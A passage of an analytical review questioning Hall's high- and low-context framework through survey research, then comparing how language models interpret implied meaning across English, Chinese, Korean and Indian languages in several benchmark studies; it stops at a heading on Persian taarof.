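Verb forms supply some of the information that the missing pronouns would. The listener can tell from the humble form in *omatase shimashita* that the speaker's side kept someone waiting and defers to that person. When the humble *mairimasu* replaces *iku*, the person going is the speaker or someone on the speaker's side.

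Japanese grammar also makes people express things that English speakers can leave out. Ide, in *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, points to the many Japanese expressions that show a speaker's attitude to the situation and the people in it. Each of the three Japanese versions of "Today is Saturday" shows in its wording how formally the speaker is treating the listener. The English sentence leaves more to context on this one point, because a reader would have to infer the formality from the occasion.

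Calling Korean a "high-context language", as Kim and colleagues do, risks attributing its speakers' habits to the language itself. The errors they traced in Korean came partly from models' poor grasp of food culture, generational differences and words that imitate sounds or movements, none of which involves dropped pronouns.

### Reference letters and team shorthand

The German reference letter illustrates all of these distinctions. By convention, "always to our full satisfaction" means the work was good, while "to our satisfaction" means it was barely adequate. The letter is indirect because it words criticism as praise. It protects the employee's face, although the employer is following rules and may have no wish to be tactful. It does not depend on collectivism, since the writer and the reader usually work for different firms and have never met, and its sentences are grammatically complete.

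The reader needs to know only a convention, not the setting or the relationship. Global IQ adds that the same German may speak plainly in an engineering review but use coded language about personnel.

A professional team's shorthand gives almost the opposite result. Suppose an engineer writes to a colleague, "Roll back Friday's release, it's doing the March thing again." This is a direct order with no special courtesy, and it could come from a team of individualists. Yet an outsider who knows every word cannot tell what is going wrong, because "the March thing" refers to something the team remembers. That makes it context in Hall's sense, whereas "roll back" is jargon with a definition and so belongs to the explicit code for anyone who has learned it.

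Like any ordinary sentence, the reference letter also relies on knowledge its readers already have, since they must know the language. Hall's definition gives no exact point at which a learned code stops being context. A workable test is to give a stranger the transcript and a good guide to the language and its formulas. The stranger could read the reference letter correctly, but would still need someone to explain what happened in March. A language model is in much the same position.

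The table lists cases that separate each notion from high-context communication.

| Notion | What it concerns | Present, with little left to context | Absent, with much left to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectness | The gap between literal form and purpose | "Can you open the window?" | "Put it back where it was" |
| Politeness | Care for face and respect for rank | A long, explicit apology | A host's pointed look at the clock |
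| Collectivism | Duty to a group | A monastery's written rule | A long-married couple in an individualist country |
| Dropped pronouns | What the grammar lets speakers omit | *Mairimasu*, where the humble verb points to the speaker | "It's Thursday", as a reminder about the bins |

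## Whether countries can be ranked by context

The familiar ranking of countries by context puts Japan, China and the Arab countries at the high end, and the United States, Germany and German-speaking Switzerland at the low end. The French and Italians come in between, and the British usually rank a little above the Americans. Teaching materials often give less detail than this. eCampusOntario's *Describing Culture*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the cultures of Latin America, Asia and Africa as its examples of high context, and those regions are home to more than four-fifths of the world's people.

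### Where the ranking comes from

The Halls wrote in 1987 that it was possible to rank the world's cultures from high to low context, but Hall never gave any country a score. The spacing in diagrams that place countries along a line is therefore not based on measurements. In *Context Matters*, a chapter on Japanese and American business communication, Komisarof defends the ranking and places Japan near the high end, but says only that Japan's average would "presumably" fall there if someone measured it.

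Hall's evidence was his own extensive experience. According to Oliver, he had supervised and worked alongside Navajo, Hopi, African American and Micronesian people, and developed some of his ideas while at the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute from 1950 to 1955. Readers cannot check this evidence because his popular books leave out nearly all detail about method. When Hall published an academic article in 1968, one commentator wished for "fewer undifferentiated 'Americans,' 'Arabs,' and 'Greeks.'" Oliver compares Hall's national labels to the "national character" studies of the 1930s and 1940s, which anthropologists had abandoned by the time of Hall's first book.

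A story about a misunderstanding between Americans and Japanese can show that the two groups read a situation differently, but not where either group stands relative to Italians. Comparing all three requires applying the same measure to each.

### Two reviews of the evidence

In *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model*, Peter Cardon (2008) reviewed 224 articles published between 1990 and 2006 in journals of business and technical communication. Cardon found no research that had validated the model with any instrument. Authors usually explained context in terms of directness, but nearly all the studies that tested this link failed to support it. Cardon concluded that Hall's idea "simply cannot be described as an empirically validated model", but added that this did not necessarily mean the theory had failed, since researchers had barely studied most of its categories.

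Kittler and colleagues (2011) systematically reviewed the literature on classifying countries as high or low context. They found that most research using these classifications rested on inadequate evidence and that its results were mixed and often contradictory. They judged the classifications flawed or, at best, very limited.

Researchers disagree on which countries are high-context. Some group Finland with Denmark, Sweden and Norway as low-context, for example, while Nishimura, Nevgi and Tella, in a comparison of Finland, Japan and India, class it with Japan as high-context.

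Some studies also appear to support the ranking but take it for granted. Croucher and colleagues (2012) compared styles of handling conflict in four countries. People in India and Thailand, which they class as high-context, preferred to avoid conflict or oblige the other side more than people in Ireland and the United States did. These results are evidence about conflict styles, and they support a ranking by context only if the reader already accepts the labels.

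### Asking people how they communicate

An early direct test supported Hall. Kim, Pan and Park (1998) gave a 16-item survey to business managers, 96 each from the United States and China and 50 from Korea. The three groups differed on 15 items, although three of those differences met only a loose statistical standard, and the Americans had the lowest overall score, as Hall would have predicted. The managers were students on three MBA programmes, so they may not have been typical of their countries. A bigger problem is that the survey covered traits that people can have while still communicating explicitly. The Chinese and Koreans were more socially oriented, avoided confrontation more and had more trouble dealing with new situations.

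Gudykunst and colleagues asked 753 students (283 in the United States, 192 in Japan, 168 in Korea and 110 in Australia) to rate themselves on 158 statements about communication, and the answers fell into eight styles. The countries differed least on speaking indirectly, the style most people associate with high context. On a seven-point scale, Americans averaged 3.41 and Japanese 3.40. On the other seven styles, country accounted for between 1% and 12% of the variation between people. The highest figure was for comfort with silence. The Americans and Australians were more at ease with it than the Japanese and Koreans, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

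Students' views of themselves predicted their communication better than country did on six of the eight styles, and accounted for 13% of the variation in indirectness. Gudykunst and colleagues did not reject the claim about national differences outright, because their samples were unusual. The Japanese and American students, for example, saw themselves as almost equally independent. This caution is fair, but the similarity also makes the ranking less useful, since a foreigner in Japan is likely to meet students.

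In 1997 the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves published a questionnaire on how indirectly people phrase their own remarks and how much they look for hidden meanings in other people's. It is better validated than most. High scorers also grasped certain indirect meanings more often and more quickly, so the answers reflect how people behave as well as how they see themselves. Korean students scored higher than American students on both parts.

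Later researchers have not always found that gap. Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025), in *Choosing One's Words*, gave the same questionnaire to 56 native speakers of English and 32 Koreans at a Texas university and found no overall difference. They also cite a 2004 study by Hara and Kim that found none between Asian and European American students in Hawaii. The Texas result is weak evidence of no difference, because the Koreans had lived in the United States for 4.4 years on average. Groups that small would also miss a gap of less than about 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time (the standard deviation measures how much people vary around their average).

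Results for Japan are similar. Komisarof reports that Richardson and Smith (2007) found Japanese respondents only modestly higher in context than Americans, with the Japanese average at the midpoint of the scale. On that evidence, Japan is higher-context than the United States but not high-context in absolute terms.

Nearly all of these researchers relied on people's descriptions of themselves. *The effect of response scale type on cross-cultural construct measures* uses Hall's concept as an example to address the difficulty of measuring language habits through language, and proposes a new answer format. Respondents may also repeat what they have heard about their own country. In *Stereotyping Communicative Styles In and Out of the Language and Culture Classroom*, Pizziconi recalls trainee teachers of Japanese, most of them native speakers, remarking that Japanese is ambiguous or that Japanese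 people don't say things clearly. Someone who believes this could tick "indirect" on a form however they talk.

### The strongest recent support

In *Empirical measurement of Hall's communication styles theory*, Friedmann, Vescovi and Weiss-Sidi (2023) report four studies with 1,285 people in which a new scale confirmed Hall's order for China, Israel and the United States. In one study, 287 Chinese respondents averaged 5.69 out of 7 and 200 Americans averaged 3.58, and the score alone identified the nationality of 87% of the Chinese and 94% of the Americans. In another, Israelis averaged 3.85, close to the Americans' 3.52 and far below the Chinese average of 5.77.

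The way the researchers built the scale makes it a much weaker test of Hall's theory. *Cross-Cultural Market Segmentation Scale* reports that they started by giving 50 statements to Chinese and American respondents. The two groups differed on 31, and the Chinese scored higher on 27 of those, as the theory required. The researchers kept only those 27, and further statistical pruning left ten. A scale made from statements that separate the two groups will naturally keep separating them. The difference itself is real, since it also appeared in fresh samples.

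It is doubtful that the difference is one of context. Seven of the ten statements concern respect, including respect for other people's time, their silence and bureaucratic process. One concerns how explicit a message is, and the other two concern queues and the definition of space. The two groups were also recruited through different online survey platforms, which may attract different sorts of people.

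### Work, friends and the language of the form

*Conversing Across Cultures* (2003), by Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, is the most instructive of the direct tests because it compared settings as well as countries. It started from the idea that American culture has inherited a Protestant belief that personal feelings don't belong at work. If so, Americans should ignore hints at the office that they would catch among friends.

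In the first experiment, 55 American, 59 Chinese and 47 Korean business students read a tactful note about someone's poor results. It praised three strengths, said that the other areas were "not as strong", and finished with "Good job!" The students had to infer the actual scores, which averaged 3.14 out of 9. Some believed the note summarised an employee's evaluation, and others believed a friend was reporting the results of a personality test.

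Almost everyone overestimated the figure, with average estimates from 5.86 to 6.44, about twice the true value. Americans did worse when they thought the note was about work (6.24) than when they thought it was between friends (5.86), while the setting made no significant difference to the Chinese or Koreans. The three nationalities did not differ reliably from each other in either setting, and the overall test for a different pattern across countries fell short of significance. This was the only experiment in the series that tested understanding instead of asking people about it, and it does not support the ranking. An American had written the note, which may have helped the American readers.

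The other three experiments used Holtgraves's questionnaire, reworded so that people answered about one particular person they knew either only at work or only outside it. In the third, the participants were 82 European American and 137 East Asian undergraduates at one American university:

| Average indirectness (out of 7) | With someone from work | With someone outside work |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 2.94 | 3.72 |
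| East Asians | 3.74 | 3.61 |

Only the Americans at work differed from the other groups. Outside work, the national difference disappeared. The second experiment, with business students in the three countries, gave the same result, except that the Koreans were also more indirect at work than outside it. The pattern remained after controlling for how collectivist each student was.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers sent the questionnaire to bilingual Thai employees of two American companies in Thailand, and 151 replied. Each person was randomly assigned a Thai or an English version. Those who answered in English described themselves as less indirect at work than outside it, as the Americans had. Those who answered in Thai reported no difference. The two groups may have been less alike than random assignment was meant to make them, because 83% of those who got the Thai version returned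 it but only 54% of those who got the English one. Still, the result suggests that the same Thai employee could come out as higher- or lower-context depending on the language of the questionnaire.

### Messages, situations and nations

People who use Hall's terms often conflate claims about messages, situations and nations. The claim about messages, that some leave more to context than others, is hard to dispute, since "It's Thursday" leaves more unsaid than a page of instructions for house-sitters.

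There is also good support for the claim that situations and relationships explain much of the difference. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues assigned the setting at random, so the difference between Americans' answers about work and about life outside it is hard to attribute to differences between the people answering. The ranking places Korean and Chinese speakers side by side, but they differ in when they are indirect, and each group varies widely, partly according to the roles of the people talking. Shared training may also matter. *A Comparison of Mexican and US American Students' Perceptions* presents the argument that a common professional and educational background can override national differences in business communication, though the evidence there is mixed.

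Some national averages differ, including those of Koreans and Americans on Holtgraves's questionnaire, East Asians and Americans at work, and, as researchers found in 2026, Japanese and Americans in their e-mails. But to be ranked, countries would have to keep roughly the same order when the measure or setting changes, and so far they don't. Japan and the United States tie on one questionnaire and differ modestly on another, and the gap between East Asians and Americans appears in some settings but not others. Kim, Pan and Park, Gudykunst and colleagues, Sanchez-Burks and colleagues, and Friedmann and colleagues all left out the Arab countries, Germany and Switzerland, which are at the two ends of the proposed ranking.

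Most of these researchers measured indirectness or social attitudes. Even a consistent ranking of countries by indirectness would not show how much people in each country rely on shared knowledge.

### From an average to a person

Even if the country averages were reliable, it would be a mistake to conclude that a particular Korean colleague is indirect because Koreans are high-context. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about an individual from a figure that describes only the group. In *Individual and cultural variations in direct communication style*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2012) surveyed 929 people in 17 countries and found that preferences for directness varied more between individuals than between cultures.

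To show the size of the mistake, the percentages below estimate how often a random person from the supposedly higher-context group would score higher than a random person from the other group. If the label carried no information, this would happen 50% of the time. The percentages are calculated from the published results and assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Average scores | How often the "higher-context" person scores higher |
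|---|---|---|
| Korean and American students, speaking indirectly (Gudykunst and colleagues) | 3.65 and 3.41 | 58% |
| East Asian and American students, indirectness at work (Sanchez-Burks and colleagues) | 3.74 and 2.94 | 68% |
| The same students, outside work | 3.61 and 3.72 | 47% |
| Chinese and American respondents, ten-statement scale (*Cross-Cultural Market Segmentation Scale*) | 5.69 and 3.58 | 97% |

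The last figure comes from statements that the researchers kept because they distinguished the two nationalities. The other figures are closer to what a manager could expect from knowing a colleague's nationality.

### The ranking as a first guess

Defenders of the ranking accept most of this. Komisarof writes that a country's point on the line is only an average, that people of every style live in every country, and that the same person is more or less explicit depending on whether they are talking to a boss or a subordinate. On this view, the ranking is useful because it describes the most common style in a country to newcomers who have no other information. Komisarof grants that the tests are inconclusive, but argues that there have been few of them and that accounts like Hall's have helped countless Americans and Japanese adapt to each other.

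Newcomers may have found the ranking useful, but those it misled are less likely to have noticed. To find out whether it helps, a trainer would have to compare newcomers who had learned the ranking with others who had learned only to check what a colleague meant. Komisarof's best story fits the ranking poorly. During a year in Oxford, Komisarof, an American, kept missing what British colleagues left unsaid, until a friend suggested imagining that they were speaking Japanese, which worked. Yet the list puts Britain in the low-context half, next to the United States, so an American using it as a first guess would expect to find little to decode in Oxford.

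Holliday argues in *'High-context' small cultures everywhere* that the high-context label is not neutral. Holliday regards it as part of a Western picture of the East in which tradition makes people indirect and group loyalty makes them less critical, while the West gets the more flattering trait in each contrast. This is a reason to distrust a list that can group three continents together and still seem informative to those who teach it, though it does not show that countries do not differ on average.

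How useful a first guess is depends on what else the listener knows. In the earlier example of the colleague who answers "It is possible", a manager who thought the direct and indirect conventions equally likely put the chance of a late report at 36%. If the colleague's nationality makes the indirect convention 60% likely, the same invented figures raise that chance to 43%. If the manager instead ignores nationality but remembers one earlier occasion when this colleague wrote "It is possible" and the report came in late, the estimate rises further. An indirect colleague is 12 times as likely as a direct one to write that and then be late, so the manager should be 92% sure that the colleague is indirect and put the chance of a late report this time at 66%.

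## How well language models read implied meaning in different languages

A language model interpreting "It is possible" usually has less context than the manager does. It has no record of the morning meeting, or of what happened the last time this colleague wrote those words. Some researchers think this lack of context affects speakers of some languages more than others. Kim and colleagues attribute models' lower scores in Korean to its "stronger reliance on linguistic and cultural context".

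In theory, language models should misread high-context speakers more often than English speakers. High-context speakers leave more of their meaning to the situation, and a model sees little of the situation. Because its training text is mostly English, it would fill the gap with English conventions. Most of these misreadings should come from taking a remark literally when the speaker meant something else.

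Any step in this argument could be wrong. A model may have been trained on enough Korean text to learn what Koreans usually mean by a phrase, or not knowing the situation may hurt it just as much in English. Several benchmarks from 2026 bear on individual steps, but none tests the whole argument.

### How much speakers leave to the situation

Surveys only weakly support the first step, since East Asian and American averages differ in some settings but not in others. The words "this" and "that" allow a more direct test, because a listener can't tell what they refer to without knowing who is standing where.

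Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, asked native speakers of English and Chinese to imagine two people at opposite ends of a long table, with one plate of fruit near each person and one in the middle. One person says, "Eat that plate of fruit", and the participant has to work out which fruit remains. Forty people in each language answered 20 such questions in which "this" or "that" was the only clue.

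The English speakers distinguished clearly between near and far when they played the person speaking. When the other person spoke, about a third of them still answered from their own perspective. The Chinese speakers switched perspectives easily, but about half took *nà* ("that") to mean the plate near the other person, and the rest took it to mean the plate near themselves.

Wang and colleagues connect the Chinese result with Hall's distinction. They add that an English recipe lists 200 grams of sugar where a Chinese one often lists *shì liàng*, "an appropriate amount". The connection is possible, but the English speakers also disagreed, about whose point of view counts. Participants also had only a written puzzle, without the nod or pointing finger that would settle the matter at a real table. The experiment shows which ambiguities these words have in each language, but not how much people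 depend on the situation to resolve them.

### What a model sees of the situation

A model that receives only text has less information than a listener in the room, whatever the language. Even in English, someone who remarks that the air feels stuffy relies on the listener to notice the closed window. Korean speakers are at a particular disadvantage only if their remarks lose more meaning without the situation than English remarks do.

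The picture test by Kim and colleagues allows a rough check, because the picture supplies the situation. In one Korean item, someone tells a driver, "I think that spot over there is empty." The correct answer is that the speaker is suggesting the driver park there, and one wrong answer is that the speaker is describing an empty space.

The models did slightly better in Korean than in English on mild hints, the most indirect level, and did much worse in Korean only on strong hints. Reliance on the situation therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower Korean scores, because it should have produced the largest gap on mild hints, where the words give the least help.

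The scores support only tentative conclusions. The test has 57 Korean items and 45 English ones, which leaves about 15 English items at each level, so one item changes a model's score by almost seven points. The items also aren't matched across languages, because specialists adapted the English ones from earlier research and native speakers wrote the Korean ones from scratch. Kim and colleagues report no human scores for comparison, so the English mild hints may simply be harder than the Korean ones.

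The researchers' test with shuffled pictures supports the same conclusion. Showing the wrong picture lowered the seven tested models' scores by an average of about seven points in English and five in Korean. The two strongest models, Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, lost an average of 11 points in English and 10 in Korean. The test has limits, since a wrong picture may mislead a model as well as deprive it of information, and some of the weaker models were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. Still, the Korean remarks do not seem to have depended more on the picture than the English ones.

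### English and Chinese on the same test

The most thorough comparison of two languages comes from Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, a benchmark of 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin. The questions in each language fall into three sets:

- 165 short scenarios, written for testing. In one, Dan accidentally trips Scott, who gets angry, and Dan says, "Everybody's being wild." The correct answer is that Dan means it was not his fault.
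- 718 questions with an indirect reply, which the model has to classify, usually as yes or no. "Are you a morning person?" gets the reply "I'm more of a night owl."
- 60 items from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The researchers condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names, so that a model could not rely on recognising the show.

The first two sets were originally written in English, and only the comedy dialogue was originally in Chinese. For the scenarios, three language models each drafted a Chinese version, and annotators picked the best draft and revised it, replacing names and idioms as needed. The researchers dropped five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese. Translating the questions makes scores comparable across the two languages, but it also means that nearly everything implied in the translated questions is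 something an English speaker would imply. The test can show whether a model has more trouble with implied meaning when the wording is Chinese, but it reveals little about how well the model understands conventions that exist in Chinese and not in English.

Cao and colleagues tested four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3) and four from American developers (Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash and three sizes of Meta's Llama). They switched off or minimized built-in reasoning in the models that had it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 20 scenarios about indirect speech and the average over all 11 tasks.

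| Model | Indirect speech, English | Indirect speech, Chinese | All tasks, English | All tasks, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 100 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 98 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 90 | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 83 | 66.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85 | 90 | 59.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 73 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75 | 75 | 53.0 | 41.9 |
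| Llama-3.2-3B | 88 | 37 | 51.1 | 36.3 |

On indirect speech, the eight models averaged 87% in English and 81% in Chinese. The whole gap comes from Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, which scored 88% in English and 37% in Chinese. The other seven averaged 86% in English and 87% in Chinese, so as a group they did not show the predicted disadvantage in Chinese.

Across all tasks, models from Chinese developers did better in Chinese than in English (70.7% against 67.4%), while American models did much worse in Chinese than in English (56.3% against 66.1%). This interaction between the language and the model's country of origin remained significant whichever single model Cao and colleagues left out.

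Among the American models, however, Gemini-3.5-Flash lost less than a point in Chinese, while the three Llamas lost between 11 and 15. Leaving out one model at a time cannot reveal this difference, because at least two Llamas always remain. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that origin and model family are confounded in their sample, and they treat the interaction as a description of these eight models, though on these figures it mostly reflects the Llamas' losses.

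Ten native English speakers and ten native Mandarin speakers at the University of Cambridge answered the 60 comedy dialogue items in their own language, averaging 77% in English and 82.5% in Chinese. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored higher in both, with 87% in English and 90% in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly matched the native speakers in Chinese with 82%. The other models scored well below them. This human baseline covers humour, irony and remarks that flout Grice's maxims, but not the indirect-speech scenarios.

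Every model did worse on dialogues than on scenarios testing the same three skills. The average score fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. Longer exchanges leave more for the reader to piece together, which seems to have hurt the models about equally in both languages.

### Training data as the cause

Cao and colleagues suggest that the Llama models did worse in Chinese because of their training text. Only about 8% of one Llama 3 training mixture was multilingual, whereas DeepSeek's developers report a heavy emphasis on Chinese. The explanation fits the pattern but is a conjecture. Testing it properly would require training the same model on different mixtures of languages and comparing the results.

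Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't establish that models apply English conventions to other people's remarks, which the argument requires. A model that simply handled Chinese less well would also lose points. Llama-3.3-70B lost 23 points on spotting deceit and 25 on scenarios about Grice's maxims, but only 3 on irony, and it gained 4 on the indirect replies. Since the scenarios and replies mean the same in both languages, a model applying English conventions would usually have answered correctly.

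Wang and colleagues come closer to testing the stronger claim. They gave the puzzle about the plates of fruit to five models from 2025 and report that, while people's answers differed between English and Chinese, the models' did not, "defaulting to English-centric reasoning". They also found that the models had trouble with the contrast between near and far, which the English speakers drew reliably, so the models' answers did not fully match the English pattern either.

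Extra training in a language has had mixed results, so a shortage of local text may not be the main problem. On the Korean and English picture test, Gemini 3 scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean, and GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%. Qwen3, a general-purpose model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 76% and 52%. A.X-4.0-VL-Light, a model of about the same size with extra Korean training, got the same scores. HyperCLOVA, a commercial Korean model, scored 78% in English and 79% in Korean, but its Korean score was still lower than Gemini 3's.

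Results for Indian languages are similar. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. When the models had to choose among four interpretations, Sarvam-105B, which was trained specifically for Indian languages, was right 77% of the time. Google's Gemma-4-31B, which has less than a third as many parameters and no such specialisation, was right 86% of the time. This suggests that general ability matters a great deal and that training on local text alone doesn't make up for a lack of it.

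### Literal readings

Cao and colleagues could check what kinds of mistakes models make because nearly every wrong option in their scenarios and comedy dialogue is labeled by type. "All of the boys were careless" is labeled a literal reading of Dan's remark, while "He likes to live in the city" is only associated with the word "wild".

As predicted, most of the models' errors were literal readings, but the share was no higher in Chinese than in English. On the scenarios, literal readings made up 79% of the errors in English and 66% in Chinese. For indirect speech, the share was above 84% in both. The models made somewhat more errors in Chinese, but the additional errors were of other kinds, and literal readings came to very roughly a fifth of all answers in either language.

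The comparison with native speakers is more favourable to the argument. On the comedy dialogue, literal readings made up these shares of the errors:

| Task | Models, English | Native speakers, English | Models, Chinese | Native speakers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Flouted maxims | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

When English speakers misread irony, they often took it literally, much as the models did. Mandarin speakers rarely made that mistake, so a model's typical error would seem odder to them. This is the study's best evidence for its argument, but the ten Mandarin speakers made only 20 mistakes about irony in total, three of which were literal readings. The English and Chinese dialogues also come from different shows.

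The Indian study gives the clearest examples of literal reading. A woman answers an invitation in Hindi with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("Let's see, I'll try"). A native speaker would understand this as a polite refusal, but the models predicted that she would come. A Tamil host urges a departing guest to stay by asking *enna avasaram* ("What is the rush?"), which the models interpreted as a question about an emergency. Of the wrong answers that Singh and colleagues could classify, 59% were the literal option, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the wrong options.

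The models did much worse when they had no list of interpretations to choose from. Singh and colleagues instead gave them a remark and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed from the remark, contradicted it or did neither. In cases where the conclusion contradicted what the speaker meant, the models recognised the contradiction 23% of the time and said that the conclusion followed 54% of the time. With a list, Gemma-4-31B chose the right interpretation for every indirect speech act in Hindi, Punjabi and Malayalam and for 89% of them in Tamil. Without one, its scores for speech acts fell to between 45% and 67%.

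The test has no English version, so these results can't show that speakers of Indian languages fare worse than English speakers. Each score for one skill in one language is based on only about nine items. Some of the errors come from the spelling, because Singh and colleagues wrote the items in the Latin alphabet, as many people in India do when they type. When choosing among interpretations, the models were right 71% of the time with this spelling and 77% with the languages' own scripts.

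### Asking what the speaker meant

A developer who worries that a model will read too literally can tell it to think about the speaker first. Cao and colleagues compared two prompts for this. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and the other asked it what the speaker thought, felt or intended. They named the second prompt after "theory of mind", the psychological term for the ability to reason about other people's minds.

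On the scenarios, asking about the speaker's mind reduced the share of errors that were literal readings from 79% to 73% in English and from 66% to 60% in Chinese. Step-by-step reasoning raised it slightly, to 80% and 67%. On the comedy dialogue, asking about the speaker's mind lowered this share by only one or two points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by two to four. Asking about the speaker's mind also improved accuracy, by two or three points on the scenarios and by three points in English and six in Chinese on the dialogue. Such a prompt therefore steers a model away from the literal meaning, but not always to the intended one.

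Step-by-step reasoning helped more with the short indirect replies, adding about four and a half points. Neither prompt helped every model. Llama-3.3-70B gained about six and a half points in Chinese from the question about the speaker's mind, while Gemini-3.5-Flash lost between one and two points in both languages. A model that already interprets speakers well may gain little from these prompts.

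The benefit may also come partly from the test. The most successful prompt wording asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning", and the literal option in these scenarios and dialogues is a wrong answer by design, so steering a model away from it nearly always helps. In an office, some colleagues who write "It is possible" mean exactly that, and a model with the same prompt might misread an honest answer as a refusal.

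Models also read too much into remarks. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) gave models English questions in short contexts and asked what the speaker was implying. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older sibling confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume, but a model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

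On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in Arai and Ren's results table, scored 67%. (Their introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o, but the table gives 62%.) The gap between people and models on these items overstates the models' usual difficulty. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which guaranteed a high human score, and they chose the hard items partly because people and the model that wrote them had disagreed. On all 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

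One remedy was the opposite of the prompt about hidden meaning: it told the model not to infer anything from a detail unless it was clearly relevant to the question. Another told the model to be charitable. Both helped the smaller models, but a third prompt, which had the model work out what the question would mean on its own before checking whether the context changed that meaning, helped them most. All three did little for the larger models.

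Models also over-read remarks in Indian languages. When a Punjabi elder tells a younger relative, "You look quite thin", the remark expresses care, but all five models that Singh and colleagues tested took it as mockery. The mistake fits the idea that the models lacked a local convention, but they were not being too literal, because a literal reading would have been closer to what the elder meant.

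### Hidden emotion in Chinese

Of the studies in this area, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies most openly on Hall's terms. It uses 480 test items in Chinese and English, and treats the two languages as stand-ins for high-context and low-context cultures. Some items test whether a model can identify a feeling that a person doesn't state. In one, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without giving details, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models detected that something was wrong but mistook quiet resistance for hurt, labelling the emotion as a sense of grievance when the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction.

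Lv and colleagues found that all nine models they tested did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. Every model recognised hidden emotions better in Chinese than in English, with average scores of 47% and 29%. GPT-5 scored 58% in Chinese and 32% in English. Lv and colleagues interpret the difference between the languages through Hall's idea that Chinese speakers put more of their meaning into implicit cues. The scores do not fit well with the claim that models disadvantage such speakers.

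The Chinese advantage may come from how the researchers made the test. They describe the English results as "cross-lingual transfer", which suggests that the scenarios were first written in Chinese, and a translation can easily lose the cue that reveals a feeling. The junior's question, for instance, sounds less pointed in English, where people often ask it sincerely. If the translation lost such cues, the English scores are weak evidence of how well the models understand what English speakers imply.

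Lv and colleagues also found that models with a larger Chinese advantage on hidden emotions tended to have a larger Chinese advantage overall (correlation 0.80). Some correlation was inevitable because the overall figure includes the hidden-emotion scores. The correlation is also based on only nine models and does not measure how people in China or English-speaking countries communicate. The link to high-context culture is the researchers' interpretation, and differences in translation or item difficulty could also explain the results.

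Choosing the right label for an emotion evidently doesn't ensure that a model's reply will show an understanding of it. Across all the questions with a correct answer, GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models in Chinese, but it ranked last in open-ended Chinese conversations about emotional problems, which the researchers rated by comparing models' replies in pairs. In one conversation, a user describes preparing a candlelit anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, named the hurt that the user had left unspoken. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the feeling, then gave a structured list of options.

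### Where strong models still fall short

On these tests, the gap between languages has almost closed for the strongest models. Gemini-3.5-Flash's Chinese score was within a point of its English score. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 differed by four or five points between English and Korean, equivalent to two or three of the Korean items. Large gaps remain for smaller models that anyone can download and run. Qwen3 and InternVL 3.5, both with about eight billion parameters, scored about 25 points lower in Korean than in English, and the Llama models scored at least 11 points lower in Chinese. A company that runs a small model on its own computers, to save money or keep its correspondence private, may still find that the model reads implied meaning much less well in some languages.

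Even strong models have trouble with everyday conversation in English. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 on 271 implicatures. The best models matched people when "some" implied "not all" and when newspaper articles implied causes. On short written exchanges, the best model scored 81% and people scored 91%. On 50 remarks from transcripts of real telephone calls, where guessing would score 50%, the best model scored 60% and people scored 78%.

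Part of that last gap comes from the scoring. A model got credit only if it judged the implied statement more likely to be true than false. People rated each statement on a seven-point scale, and an implicature counted as recognised if its rating was above the raters' own average. Half the statements they rated came with a follow-up that cancelled the implied meaning, which lowered that average and made it easier for people to get credit.

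The follow-ups tested whether a listener could catch a hint and then drop it. For example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. Aya then adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. With the telephone calls, people managed both steps 72% of the time and the best model 40%, though the easier standard applies here too. Hints often change in this way over a long e-mail thread, but a benchmark with one remark per question does not test this.

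Models released since these studies may well score higher. Cao and colleagues' scenarios leave little room to measure any improvement, because Gemini-3.5-Flash got 97% of them right in English and 95% in Chinese with its built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Distinguishing stronger models would take material more like the telephone calls, or remarks whose meaning depends on a convention that English speakers don't share.

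## Persian taarof as a test of models

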